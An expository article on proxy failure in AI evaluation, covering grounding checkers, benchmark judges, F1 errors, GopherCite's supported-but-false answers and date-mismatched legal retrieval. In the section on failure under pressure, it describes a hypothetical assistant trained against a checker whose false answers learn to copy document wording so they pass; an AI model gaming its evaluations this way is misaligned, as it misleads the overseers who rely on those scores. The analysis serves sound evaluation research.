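# Proxy failure in AI safety evaluation: when groundedness, correct format or agreement is taken for truth or safety

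## Properties, proxies and what it means for a proxy to fail

AI developers and outside auditors evaluate language models largely to learn whether their answers are true and whether the systems are safe to use. Both are hard to observe, because checking a single answer can take an expert an afternoon and a system's safety depends partly on situations that haven't arisen yet. Evaluators therefore measure easier things, such as whether an answer is supported by a document, has the right format, matches a stored answer or agrees with other answers, and whether the system refused a harmful request. These measurements are informative, but inferring truth or safety from them requires assumptions that can be false.

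Suppose an airline runs an assistant that answers passengers' questions from the airline's own baggage page. A passenger asks about the weight limit for cabin bags, and the assistant replies that it is 10 kg and applies to every fare. A checking program compares each of these two claims with the page and finds support for both, so the reply gets a perfect score. But the airline cut the limit to 8 kg last spring and didn't update the page. The reply is false, and the passenger has to pay at the gate. The checker worked correctly, but it only tested whether the reply matched the page, and the passenger had asked about the airline's actual rules.

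The *target property* is what the evaluator wants to know about, here the truth of the reply. The *proxy* is a property that the evaluator can check and measures in place of the target, here support from the page. *Proxy failure* occurs when the proxy's value no longer supports the conclusion that someone draws from it about the target. The score can still be accurate, as the airline's was, because the failure is in the inference drawn from it.

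Evaluators often have to use a proxy. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), an article on proxies in neuroscience, economics and ecology, attributes this partly to the fact that many goals are not "legible", meaning that observing them directly is impractical. A city that wants fewer rats cannot continuously count its living rats, but it can count dead ones.

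Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, distinguishes "subset proxies" from "correlated proxies". A subset proxy measures only some of the features that make up its target, as a step count does for health. A correlated proxy need not share any features with its target; people use it because they believe the two move together. A refusal rate looks like a subset proxy for safety, since turning down harmful requests is one part of being safe. Support from a document is closer to a correlated proxy for truth. Most claims aren't made true by appearing in a document, but claims in well-maintained documents are true often enough for the proxy to be useful.

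A proxy's *construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading its score as a measure of the stated property. The term comes from psychology, where researchers also cannot directly observe properties such as depression or social skill. *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on John and colleagues, argues that making a proxy more legible can make it less faithful to what it stands for. It quotes the American testing standards, under which evidence must "support the intended interpretation of test scores for specific uses". Validity therefore depends on how a score is interpreted and for what purpose, so the same test can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

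### One check, two populations

Two numbers measure how well a pass-or-fail check tracks its target. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers the check passes, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of bad answers it passes. A perfect check would have a sensitivity of 100% and a false-pass rate of 0%.

Suppose a check passes 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones. We should expect a high false-pass rate like this wherever the documents are poor, because a checker that compares answers with a document cannot reject a false answer that repeats a false document.

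Given 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true, the check would pass 720 of the true answers and 120 of the 200 false ones. Of the 840 that pass, 86% are true. A reader who believed every answer would be right 80% of the time, so the check helps modestly.

The same check, run on 1,000 answers to contested questions of which only 300 are true, passes 270 true answers and 420 false ones. Of the 690 that pass, 39% are true, so a reader who trusts every passed answer is now wrong more often than right.

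| | Ordinary questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| True answers among 1,000 | 800 | 300 |
| True answers that pass (90%) | 720 | 270 |
| False answers that pass (60%) | 120 | 420 |
| All answers that pass | 840 | 690 |
| Share of passed answers that are true | 86% | 39% |
| Share of rejected answers that are true | 50% | 10% |

Write *p* for the share of answers that are true before any check, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-pass rate. The share of passed answers that are true is then

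$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is true by *s*/*f*, here 1.5, in any population. On ordinary questions, the odds rise from 4:1 to 6:1. On contested ones, they rise from 3:7 to 9:14, which is still below even. The odds after a pass differ only because the starting odds differ. With these error rates, at least 40% of the answers must be true to begin with for a pass to make an answer at least as likely to be true as false.

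The same check therefore supports different conclusions in different populations of questions. An evaluator might validate it on ordinary questions and find that 86% of the answers that pass are true. Using that figure for contested questions would be wrong by about 47 percentage points, even though the original measurement was correct.

This calculation favors the check by keeping both error rates fixed. In practice they can change too. Contested questions probably come with worse documents, which let more false answers through. A similar problem occurs in psychology with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item test of social ability that researchers use across many countries and patient groups. The Higgins commentary, printed with John and colleagues, reports that the statistical structure of the test's scores differs between ethnic and linguistic groups within one country, and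 that half of the samples in a recent meta-analysis fell below the usual standard for internal consistency (roughly, whether the items measure the same thing). Researchers still compare total scores between populations. The publication standards that the commentary cites recommend estimating validity afresh in one's own sample wherever possible. For a check on a language model, that means taking a sample of the relevant kind of answers and finding out which are true.

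### Certifying, estimating, ranking

People want different things from a score. A passenger reading a reply from an airline's assistant wants to know whether that reply is true, the airline's manager wants to know what share of replies are true, and a software buyer wants to know which of two assistants is better. Certifying an output, estimating a rate and ranking systems all rely on the same check, but they depend on different features of it.

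For certification, the relevant figure is the share of passed answers that are true. On ordinary questions that share is 86%, so about one passed answer in seven is false. This may be acceptable for restaurant tips but is useless for drug doses, and a larger test set will not raise the share.

Someone estimating a rate needs to know how many answers are false, not which ones, but the raw pass rate can still mislead them. On ordinary questions it is 84%, close to the true figure of 80%, because the 80 true answers that the check wrongly rejects nearly offset the 120 false ones that it wrongly passes. On contested questions the errors no longer offset each other, and the pass rate is 69% although only 30% of the answers are true. An evaluator who knows how often the check rejects true answers and how often it passes false ones can correct for this. The close match on ordinary questions is luck,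 and a manager who saw it without knowing those error rates might well conclude that the pass rate approximates the truth rate everywhere.

A check can rank two assistants correctly even if neither pass rate is close to the assistant's share of true answers. If both assistants face the same questions and the check has the same error rates for both, the one with more true answers has the higher expected pass rate, provided the check passes true answers more often than false ones. For example, if 80% of assistant A's answers and 70% of assistant B's are true, the check might pass 84% of A's and 81% of B's. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to three. With 1,000 answers from each assistant, a three-point gap is less than two standard errors, so sampling error could reverse the order.

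The condition most likely to fail is the one about equal error rates. Suppose B's style is closer to the wording of its documents, so the check passes 80% of B's false answers but only 60% of A's. The check now passes 630 of B's true answers and 240 of its false ones, for a pass rate of 87%. B therefore scores higher than A despite giving a hundred fewer true answers. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the check treats the two systems' styles of error differently, and testing it on A alone could not reveal that difference.

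A proxy can fail at ranking models and still be useful for other purposes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on language-model evaluation and safety, describes an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks, or standard test sets. Twenty-nine showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. A saturated benchmark may still support the claim that these models handle its material well, but it gives little ground for saying which model handles it best. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise conclude that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid but weakens inferences from small differences in score. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Much published ranking therefore lacks the calculations needed to judge whether a three-point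 gap could be due to chance.

A pass can be strong evidence that an individual answer is true even when the pass rate is a poor estimate of how often the assistant is right. Suppose a strict check passes only 10% of true answers and 0.5% of false ones. On the ordinary questions, where the assistant gives 800 true answers and 200 false ones, the check passes 80 true answers and 1 false one. Nearly every answer that passes is true, but the pass rate is 8.1% when the assistant is right 80% of the time.

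### Static failure and failure under pressure

The airline's checker is an example of *static failure*, in which the proxy and the target differ before anyone tries to raise the score. Nobody had tuned the assistant to pass the checker, and the page was out of date before the first passenger asked. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* attributes such gaps to limits of time and money. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information does not exist yet. A standardised test can include only a limited number of items.

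*Failure under pressure* occurs when a person or a training process raises the score in a way that weakens the link between the proxy and the target. In the example of the 1,000 ordinary questions, suppose the developer trains the assistant on the checker's verdicts. The assistant becomes no more accurate, but its false answers now follow the wording of the documents so closely that the check passes 90% of them, the same share as of true ones. The pass rate rises from 84% to 90%, the developer's best score so far. But the passed answers consist of 720 true and 180 false ones, so 80% are true, the same share as among all the answers. A pass therefore no longer makes an answer more likely to be true.

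This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Taken literally, that is too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more narrowly that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target in some reference population does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It adds that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful. How much a measure degrades depends on the measure and on what the system being optimised can do.

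John and colleagues give the most general account of the mechanism. A *regulator* pursues a *goal* by rewarding or selecting *agents* based on a *proxy*, which is some output or property of each agent that approximates the goal. Their leading example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials wanted fewer rats and paid residents for rat corpses, then for tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. The officials were the regulator, a smaller rat population was the goal, the residents were the agents, and the corpses and later the tails were the proxy. In the training example, the developer is the regulator, true answers are the goal, the assistant is the agent, and the checker's verdict is the proxy. An agent in this sense need not intend anything or even act, because a process that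 keeps high-scoring variants and discards the others can produce the same failure.

On this account, pressure towards failure arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do little or nothing for the goal. Breeding rats and copying a page's phrasing around a wrong conclusion are two such ways. John and colleagues add that these routes often seem to take less effort than pursuing the goal itself, which is why agents find them. John and colleagues do not claim that failure must follow, since something else in the system may hold the pressure in check. For instance, a company whose internal targets drift too far from profit eventually goes bankrupt.

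This account doesn't cover the airline case, where the proxy failed even though the first condition, feedback on the assistant, was missing. Several commentators raised the general point that a proxy can fail without feedback. Kapeller and colleagues, sociologists of science writing in the same issue, offered three examples of failing proxies from academic life and argued that only one, research evaluation, clearly fits the definition. In the other two, the measure overlaps too little with the goal, and no feedback loop widens the gap. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), the reply to the commentaries, accepts this. It calls the failure "open" when a proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimisation process and "closed" when optimisation makes the proxy worse, and it says the original definition covered only closed failure. This distinction is very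 nearly the one between static failure and failure under pressure. Other writers keep the narrow usage. Neth, for example, reserves "proxy failure" for the harm that comes from maximising a proxy.

The psychologist Bruce Burns discusses proxy failure in a commentary on heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, people judge how common an event is by how readily examples come to mind, and a hospital may decide how to treat heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions, about heart rate, age and blood pressure. These rules rely on proxies, and they go wrong, as when heavy news coverage makes a rare event seem common, but they do not normally get worse through use. Burns suggests that this is because memory and judgement do not have conflicting goals, and doctors want roughly what their hospital wants. He infers that the cure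 for proxy failure may be to align goals better and leave the proxy as it is.

That seems right for Hanoi but doesn't help the airline, because an assistant with no incentive to please the checker would still repeat the outdated page. A check that evaluators run once, on a system that nobody trained against it, behaves much like one of Burns's heuristics. It may be badly wrong, but at a steady rate that evaluators can measure.

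Braganza and colleagues observe that relying more heavily on the proxy may help in open failure but tends to make closed failure worse. If the airline checks only half its replies, extending the check to the other half will remove a larger share of the false replies than of the true ones. Rewarding the assistant more heavily for passing the check, however, is what raised the false-pass rate to 90%.

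Open and closed failures are not always easy to tell apart, because the classification depends on the regulator and the goal, which have to be named first. The reply first classes the poor measurement practices in psychology as an open failure, since the pursuit of accurate understanding is not what makes the tests bad. It then notes that if the goal is to publish valid measures, the same case becomes a closed failure, because competition for journal space rewards scores that are easy to read over scores that are faithful.

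Skipping that step can lead evaluators to look for the wrong cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses healthcare costs, used as a proxy for a patient's health risk, under the heading of proxy gaming, alongside the rat tails and a reward system for boat races. The rat tails are a case of gaming, but healthcare costs look more like a static failure. A patient with poor access to doctors has low healthcare costs however ill he is, and would even if no hospital had ever used costs to decide who needs care. Evaluators would find this fault by comparing patients' costs with their illnesses, not by looking for patients who game the measure.

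## What "grounded in the document" measures and how it is scored

The airline's checker measured *groundedness*, the degree to which a given document or set of passages supports the claims in an answer. Many papers call this faithfulness to the source. A checker needs only the answer and the document to assess groundedness.

Writers use these words differently. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024) defines groundedness as the extent to which the source material supports a response, but its fuller account also covers whether the response addresses the question. Writers use "factual" even more loosely. *FACTS Grounding* (Google DeepMind, 2024), the announcement of a public benchmark, counts a response as "factually accurate" if the document fully supports it, so a faithful summary of a false document would qualify. *Autonomous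 Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, separates whether a claim is true from whether the cited evidence entails it.

Suppose a swimming pool's leaflet lists a weekday opening time of 7 a.m. and an adult ticket price of €6. The pool has since raised the price to €7. The leaflet leaves out that the pool is 25 metres long and that it has no sauna.

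| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "The pool opens at 7 on weekdays." The leaflet has this time, and it is right. | "An adult ticket costs €6." The leaflet has this price, but it is out of date. |
| **Not grounded** | "The pool is 25 metres long." It is, but the leaflet doesn't give the length. | "The pool has a sauna." It has none, and the leaflet doesn't mention one. |

A grounding check separates the rows of this table but not the columns, so it passes the outdated price and fails the correct length. An assistant that knew the new price and answered "€7" would do even worse, because its answer contradicts the leaflet. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google DeepMind's benchmark, deliberately forbids models from using outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. This rule is right for some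 tasks, such as telling a lawyer what a contract provides for, but the swimmer needs to know the current price.

Relevance and completeness are also different from groundedness, because they depend on the question. If the swimmer asks about the price and the assistant gives the opening time, the answer is grounded and true but irrelevant. If the leaflet lists separate weekday and weekend hours and the assistant gives only the weekday hours, every claim is grounded but the answer is incomplete.

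### From an answer to a score

Most checkers first split the answer into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. Some treat each sentence as a claim. RefChecker, an Amazon tool that Trautmann and colleagues tested, uses a language model to extract triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (pool, opens at, 7 a.m.).

The checker then compares each claim with the passages. It can do this with little compute by measuring how similar the claim's wording is to each sentence of the document, but this can miss contradictions because "opens at 7" and "opens at 9" are nearly identical as text. RefChecker instead gives a language model the whole document once for every claim, which is slow for long answers.

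The model checks whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is true. The usual verdicts are supported, contradicted and neither. Jacovi and colleagues add a label for sentences that need no support. In their example, the document describes apples as red fruits and bananas as yellow ones. "Bananas are green" contradicts the document, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

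The same answer can be judged grounded or ungrounded, depending on how strict the judge's instructions are. Under one of Jacovi and colleagues' prompts, the judge must quote indisputable evidence for every sentence it accepts and may use only trivial world knowledge. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which generates tests for model judges, uses a checker that accepts paraphrases and reasonable inferences from several statements together.

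Finally, the checker combines the verdicts into a score, most simply the share of claims that the document supports. For example, a café's menu lists a "Brownie with dark chocolate, baked here every morning, €3.50." A customer with a nut allergy asks the café's assistant whether she can eat it, and the assistant's reply contains four claims.

| Claim in the reply | Verdict against the menu | Points |
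|---|---|---|
| The café bakes the brownie every morning. | Supported | 1 |
| It costs €3.50. | Supported | 1 |
| It has dark chocolate in it. | Supported | 1 |
| It contains no nuts. | Neither supported nor contradicted | 0 |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. It would also have been 0.75 if the last claim had been "It is our best seller", even though that claim would not endanger anyone's health. The assistant could raise its score to 9/10 by adding six supported claims about the café's other cakes while leaving the claim about nuts in place.

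An evaluator could weight the claims. With a weight of 10 for the claim about nuts and 1 for each of the others, the original reply scores 3/13, or about 0.23. But someone has to set the weights, and they depend on who is asking, since most customers don't care about nuts. A cruder remedy is to fail any answer that contains an unsupported claim. This fails the original reply, but it also fails the reply about the best seller.

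Trautmann and colleagues built a dataset around this kind of error by having a language model make small changes to grounded legal answers. One query asks when the duty to preserve documents for a lawsuit ends. In the grounded answer, the duty lasts until the case is over or until the party has no good reason to expect a lawsuit any more. The altered version replaces the second condition with the filing of a motion to dismiss. The other two sentences, on when the duty begins and what it requires, are unchanged and grounded, but the altered one is the only sentence that answers the query.

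### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding applies the stricter rule, under which a response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim. Google DeepMind published 860 of its 1,719 examples and kept the other 859 private. Each example contains a document of up to roughly 20,000 words, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The subjects include medicine, law and finance, but Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

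Model judges assess each response in two phases. They first check whether it addresses the request, because a system could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing. Asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a model might reply that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges too. The document fully supports this answer, but the judges disqualify it. The original version disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed, so the filter removed only the worst cases. Even so, it lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved one model from first place to second.

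The judges then check whether the document supports the response. Each judge's score is the share of responses it passes, and the benchmark averages these scores. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because they found that models rated their own outputs about 3% higher than other models' outputs.

The current version, Grounding v2, keeps the same examples but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for this version and for questions that models had to answer from memory.

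| Model | Grounding v2 (%) | Questions from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro are level on grounding, within a margin of about two points, but Gemini 3 Pro answered well over twice as many of the memory questions correctly. This shows that a grounding score is a poor guide to what a model knows. Cheng and colleagues kept only memory questions that five other models had all got wrong, so the low scores on them don't show how often these two models err in ordinary use.

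A score of 74.2% also doesn't mean 74.2% of the responses were grounded. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 responses. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses passed, of 252 | 210 (83%) | 183 (73%) |
| Ungrounded responses passed, of 68 | 35 (51%) | 22 (32%) |
| All responses passed, of 320 | 245 (77%) | 205 (64%) |

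The human raters found 79% of the responses grounded, while the average of the two judges is 70%. The benchmark would have understated groundedness by about eight points here, even though one judge passed half of the ungrounded responses and the other passed a third. A pass from Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplies the odds that a response is grounded by only 1.6, and a pass from GPT-5 by 2.2. Both figures concern groundedness as human raters judge it, and a response they judge grounded can still be false.

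These error rates depend a good deal on whether the judge assesses a response as a whole or sentence by sentence. When Jacovi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, one of the original judges, for a single verdict on each response, it passed 94% of the ungrounded ones. When they had it label each sentence and quote the evidence, it passed 32% of them, but it also rejected 17% of the grounded responses, up from 1%.

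### Errors in the verdict

Researchers usually summarise a checker's accuracy as an *F1 score*, which combines two shares. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of the checker's verdicts of a given kind that are right, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of the cases of that kind that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 of the 320 responses, and 33 of those were ungrounded, so its precision on ungrounded responses is 44%. The full set contained 68 ungrounded responses, so its recall is 49% and its F1 is 46%. Its F1 on grounded responses is 85%, and the average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, is 65%. The 46% is the figure that matters for catching unsupported answers, and a reader who saw only the 85% would think the judge much better at this than it is.

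Ding and colleagues report that on AttributionBench, which tests whether cited evidence supports a claim, even models trained for the task level off near 80% F1. If supported and unsupported claims are equally common and the errors are split evenly between them, that score means one verdict in five is wrong. In 2024, Trautmann and colleagues' best method also reached a macro-F1 of 0.8 on legal answers. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) cite slightly higher figures for two specialised checkers on the ClearFacts test set, 81% for MiniCheck and about 84% for ClearCheck. Because the tests differ, these figures don't show how much checkers have improved.

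SEVA is a small checker model that outputs reasons for its verdicts, which makes some of its errors easy to see. In one case, the claim is that a policy "was implemented to reduce emissions", and the source describes a regulation enacted with the goal of "lowering greenhouse gas output". SEVA rejected the claim as an overreach on the grounds that "emissions" is the broader term. But greenhouse gases are emissions, so a regulation meant to lower their output is meant to reduce emissions, and the human label marks the claim as supported.

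SEVA can also be too lenient. In a case that Yuan and colleagues present as a success, it accepted the claim "reduced mortality by 30%" based on a source that gives the reduction as approximately one-third. Its stated reason was that the two figures are equivalent, but they aren't. The source would also be true if the reduction were 34%, so it does not entail a reduction of 30%.

On the 1,590 claims of ClearFacts, SEVA rejected 36% of the supported claims and accepted 25% of the unsupported ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute the excess rejections to SEVA's training, which rewarded rejections for naming an error type and for proposing a correction, so there were more ways to earn reward by rejecting a claim than by accepting it. SEVA's F1 is only 69%, and the larger checkers do better, so its error rates don't represent the whole field.

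When one unsupported claim fails the whole response, a checker's errors on single claims compound. Suppose a checker recognises 90% of supported claims and its errors are independent. A fully supported answer then passes 66% of the time if it has four claims (0.9⁴) and 35% of the time if it has ten (0.9¹⁰), so a system can raise its score by making fewer claims.

### Claims that go unscored

Some claims never reach the entailment step. Tang and colleagues instruct their checker not to extract negative claims, such as "X is not Y", unless the document directly contradicts them, reasoning that absence cannot be verified claim by claim. This reasoning has some merit, since few documents list everything that isn't the case. The rule also suits their purpose of filtering out synthetic conversations with unintended errors, because a checker that rejected every negative statement would probably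 discard many sound conversations.

In the café, however, the rule removes the claim about nuts. The menu supports all three remaining claims, so the score rises from 0.75 to 1.00. A careful assistant would have told the customer that the menu doesn't mention nuts and that she should ask the staff. But the prompt also excludes statements of the form "X doesn't mention Z", so the careful reply and the dangerous one get the same score. Much of the safety information people need is negative in form, such as that one drug does not interact with another or that a cable is not live.

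A metric built on extracted claims also misses a report's hardest assertions when the report leaves them out or words them too loosely to check, as Ding and colleagues point out. The assistant could drop the sentence about nuts and score 3/3. It could also write "You should be fine", which a judge might well class as an opinion that needs no support.

The first phase of FACTS Grounding catches the extreme cases, but a response that covers two of the document's three main points may well pass. To detect the missing point, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer contains. Cheng and colleagues use such lists in a separate benchmark of questions about images. Human annotators wrote down the essential facts for each question, and a judge checks whether the response covers them and, separately, whether it contradicts anything. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its responses and Gemini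 2.5 Pro in 59%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on covering the essential facts, with 68% to GPT-5's 60%. When a response has to pass both checks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 47% and GPT-5 44%, a gap within the margin of error.

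## Why a grounded answer can still be false

A claim can pass every step of a grounding check and still be false. To get from "the document supports this claim" to "this claim is true", an evaluator has to assume five things:

1. The checker judged entailment correctly.
2. The passage is true.
3. Its writer meant it literally.
4. It applies to the date, place and definitions in the question.
5. Nothing left out of it would reverse the conclusion.

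The first premise is about the checker, and the error rates of model judges show that this premise is often false. The other four are about the passage, and a checker that receives only an answer and a passage usually can't test them.

Even if each premise is fairly reliable, the doubts add up. Grant that every passage is literal and complete. Suppose that 95% of the checker's passes are right about entailment, that 90% of the passages are true, and that 90% apply to the question asked. If the three are independent, the share of passed answers for which all of them hold is

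$$0.95\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.77$$

The failures are probably not independent, since a neglected website tends to be both inaccurate and out of date. However they overlap, the share of answers with none of them must lie between 75%, if no two coincide, and 90%, if they coincide as much as possible. The share of true answers may be a little higher, because an answer can be right by luck, for example when a passage about the wrong year gives a figure that is also correct for the right year.

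A perfect entailment checker would raise the 77% only to 81%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a weaker checker. Of the FACTS Grounding responses it passed, 86% were grounded, and using that figure instead of 95% lowers the product to 69%.

### False passages

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had switched off its transponder and flown secretly into Iran. Their evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24, showing a route of the Luxembourg airline Cargolux. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, reports that none of the flights had entered Iranian airspace, which both Flightradar24 and Cargolux confirmed. NewsGuard asked eleven chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it as fact.

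Even a chatbot limited to reputable sources could have found this claim, and a grounding checker would have passed it. The Telegraph and the Australian outlet News.com.au, which NewsGuard gives trust scores of 75 and 100 out of 100, had both run the story. NewsGuard's staff settled the matter by going beyond the published reports to the flight histories and the companies themselves, which a grounding check doesn't do.

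### Passages not meant literally

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) showed early on, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, that a supported answer can still be false. At DeepMind, they trained GopherCite, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to answer questions from Google Search results and back each answer with a verbatim quote. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and on 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

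The team then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions chosen to mislead, and had raters assess the same answers twice. In one assessment, they saw each answer with its quote and judged plausibility and support as before. In the other, they saw the answer without the quote, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true of the real world and whether it was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised.

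| | GopherCite (%) | Gopher, the original model without quotes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | 59.3 | not applicable |
| Truthful | 22.4 | 31.0 |
| Informative | 96.9 | 82.2 |
| Truthful and informative | 22.2 | 21.2 |

Since only 22.4% of GopherCite's answers were truthful, at most 22.4% can have been both truthful and supported. The share that was supported, plausible and untruthful is therefore at least

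$$59.3\%-22.4\%=36.9\%$$

At least 62% of the answers that passed the support test on these questions were false, so taking a pass as a sign of truth would have been wrong more often than right.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. A strict entailment check should reject the first, because a company's use of a slogan doesn't entail that the slogan is true. The second is a clearer example of the third premise failing. The quoted sentence does describe a fireman whose job is to burn books and the houses that hide them, but readers have to know that he is a character in a novel to tell that it isn't about real firemen.

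The rating instructions should have prevented both passes, since they told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, and the raters' comments suggest that they did know. Menick and colleagues explain that such cases hadn't come up in the training data, so nobody had noticed the problem when checking the quality of the ratings. A deeper reason, they say, is that GopherCite had to quote something, and if no web page states that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, a true answer has nothing to quote. The system could do well when somebody had published a correction. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that 90% goes unused.

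TruthfulQA's questions are misleading by design, and the team didn't score truth separately on the other sets, so these figures don't show how often GopherCite's supported answers were false on ordinary questions. They also don't show that quoting made the model worse. Gopher was truthful more often but gave more uninformative answers, and the two systems scored nearly the same on answers that were both truthful and informative. Current chatbots would probably recognise a drinks slogan, but the requirement to quote still favours whatever people have written down, and people seldom write down that an absurd thing is false.

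### Right for another year, state or definition

A passage can be true and literal but answer a different question. The standard rate of French corporate income tax was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022. All of these rates come from article 219 of the tax code, which kept its number as its text changed. For a question about 2018, a system that holds only the current code will find the right article but return the current rate of 25%.

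In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) call this error temporal misgrounding. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant text and then writes its answer from it. The researchers collected 32,436 dated versions of French tax provisions and wrote 209 questions about figures that had changed, such as allowances and thresholds. Eleven models answered each question under four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right article and the exact figure for the date in question.

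| What the model had to work from | Correct answers, mean of 11 models |
|---|---|
| Its memory alone | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for the date asked about | 99.1% |
| The results of a search that took the date into account | 98.3% |

The two low figures largely result from how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that no model had answered from memory in four attempts, and for 208 of the 209, the current text doesn't contain the right figure. So the 2.7% is not an estimate of how often legal assistants are right. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative because only the version of the article differs. Given the right version, the models almost always extracted the right figure, so their reading was not the problem. Ordinary search struggles to find that version because successive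 versions of an article have nearly identical text, often differing in a single number.

Whether a grounding check catches the error depends on how the extracted claim is worded. A strict checker should reject "The rate in 2018 was 25%", because the current article doesn't entail it. But if the assistant answers a question about 2018 with "The standard rate is 25%", the extracted claim has no date, and the current article fully supports it.

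An answer can also be false because it gives the figure for another place or uses another definition. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) compared two models' answers about Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, with the income limits that each state sets as a percentage of the federal poverty line. Asked for Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly answered 41%, which was Iowa's limit and had been Oklahoma's in 2018. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Massachusetts's limit for pregnant women as 305%, which is the limit in Missouri and West Virginia. The right figure is 205%. Some other answers were wrong only by definition. States' limits can include or exclude a standard allowance of five percentage points, and 11 of Claude's 62 consistent wrong answers and 6 of GPT's 68 would have been right under the other convention.

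Of the wrong answers, 51 of Claude's 62 and 53 of GPT's 68 matched a limit in force in another state, a limit the same state had used in an earlier year or under the other convention, or a federal limit. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because fifty states and the District of Columbia set so many limits. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong answer about a rule is often the right answer to a related question, and a careless search could easily turn up a genuine document to support it. The models were answering from memory, so the experiment doesn't show that documents misled them.

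Questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them are common outside law too. Feng cites Zhang and Choi (2021), who found that they make up about 16.5% of NQ-Open, a widely used set of factual questions.

### What the passage leaves out

The fifth premise is logically redundant, because if a true passage entails a claim, no further fact can make the claim false. The premise still matters in practice because writers often state a rule in one place and its exception in another, and many checkers accept reasonable inferences as well as strict entailments.

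Suppose a medicine's leaflet gives the adult dose as two tablets and, three pages later, halves it for people with liver disease. A patient with liver disease asks how much to take, and the search tool fetches only the passage with the standard adult dose. "Take two tablets" passes the groundedness check, and nothing in the fetched text shows that it is wrong for this patient. Menick and colleagues give an example in which the missing text is in other documents. An answer that quotes one study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several later studies failed to replicate it.

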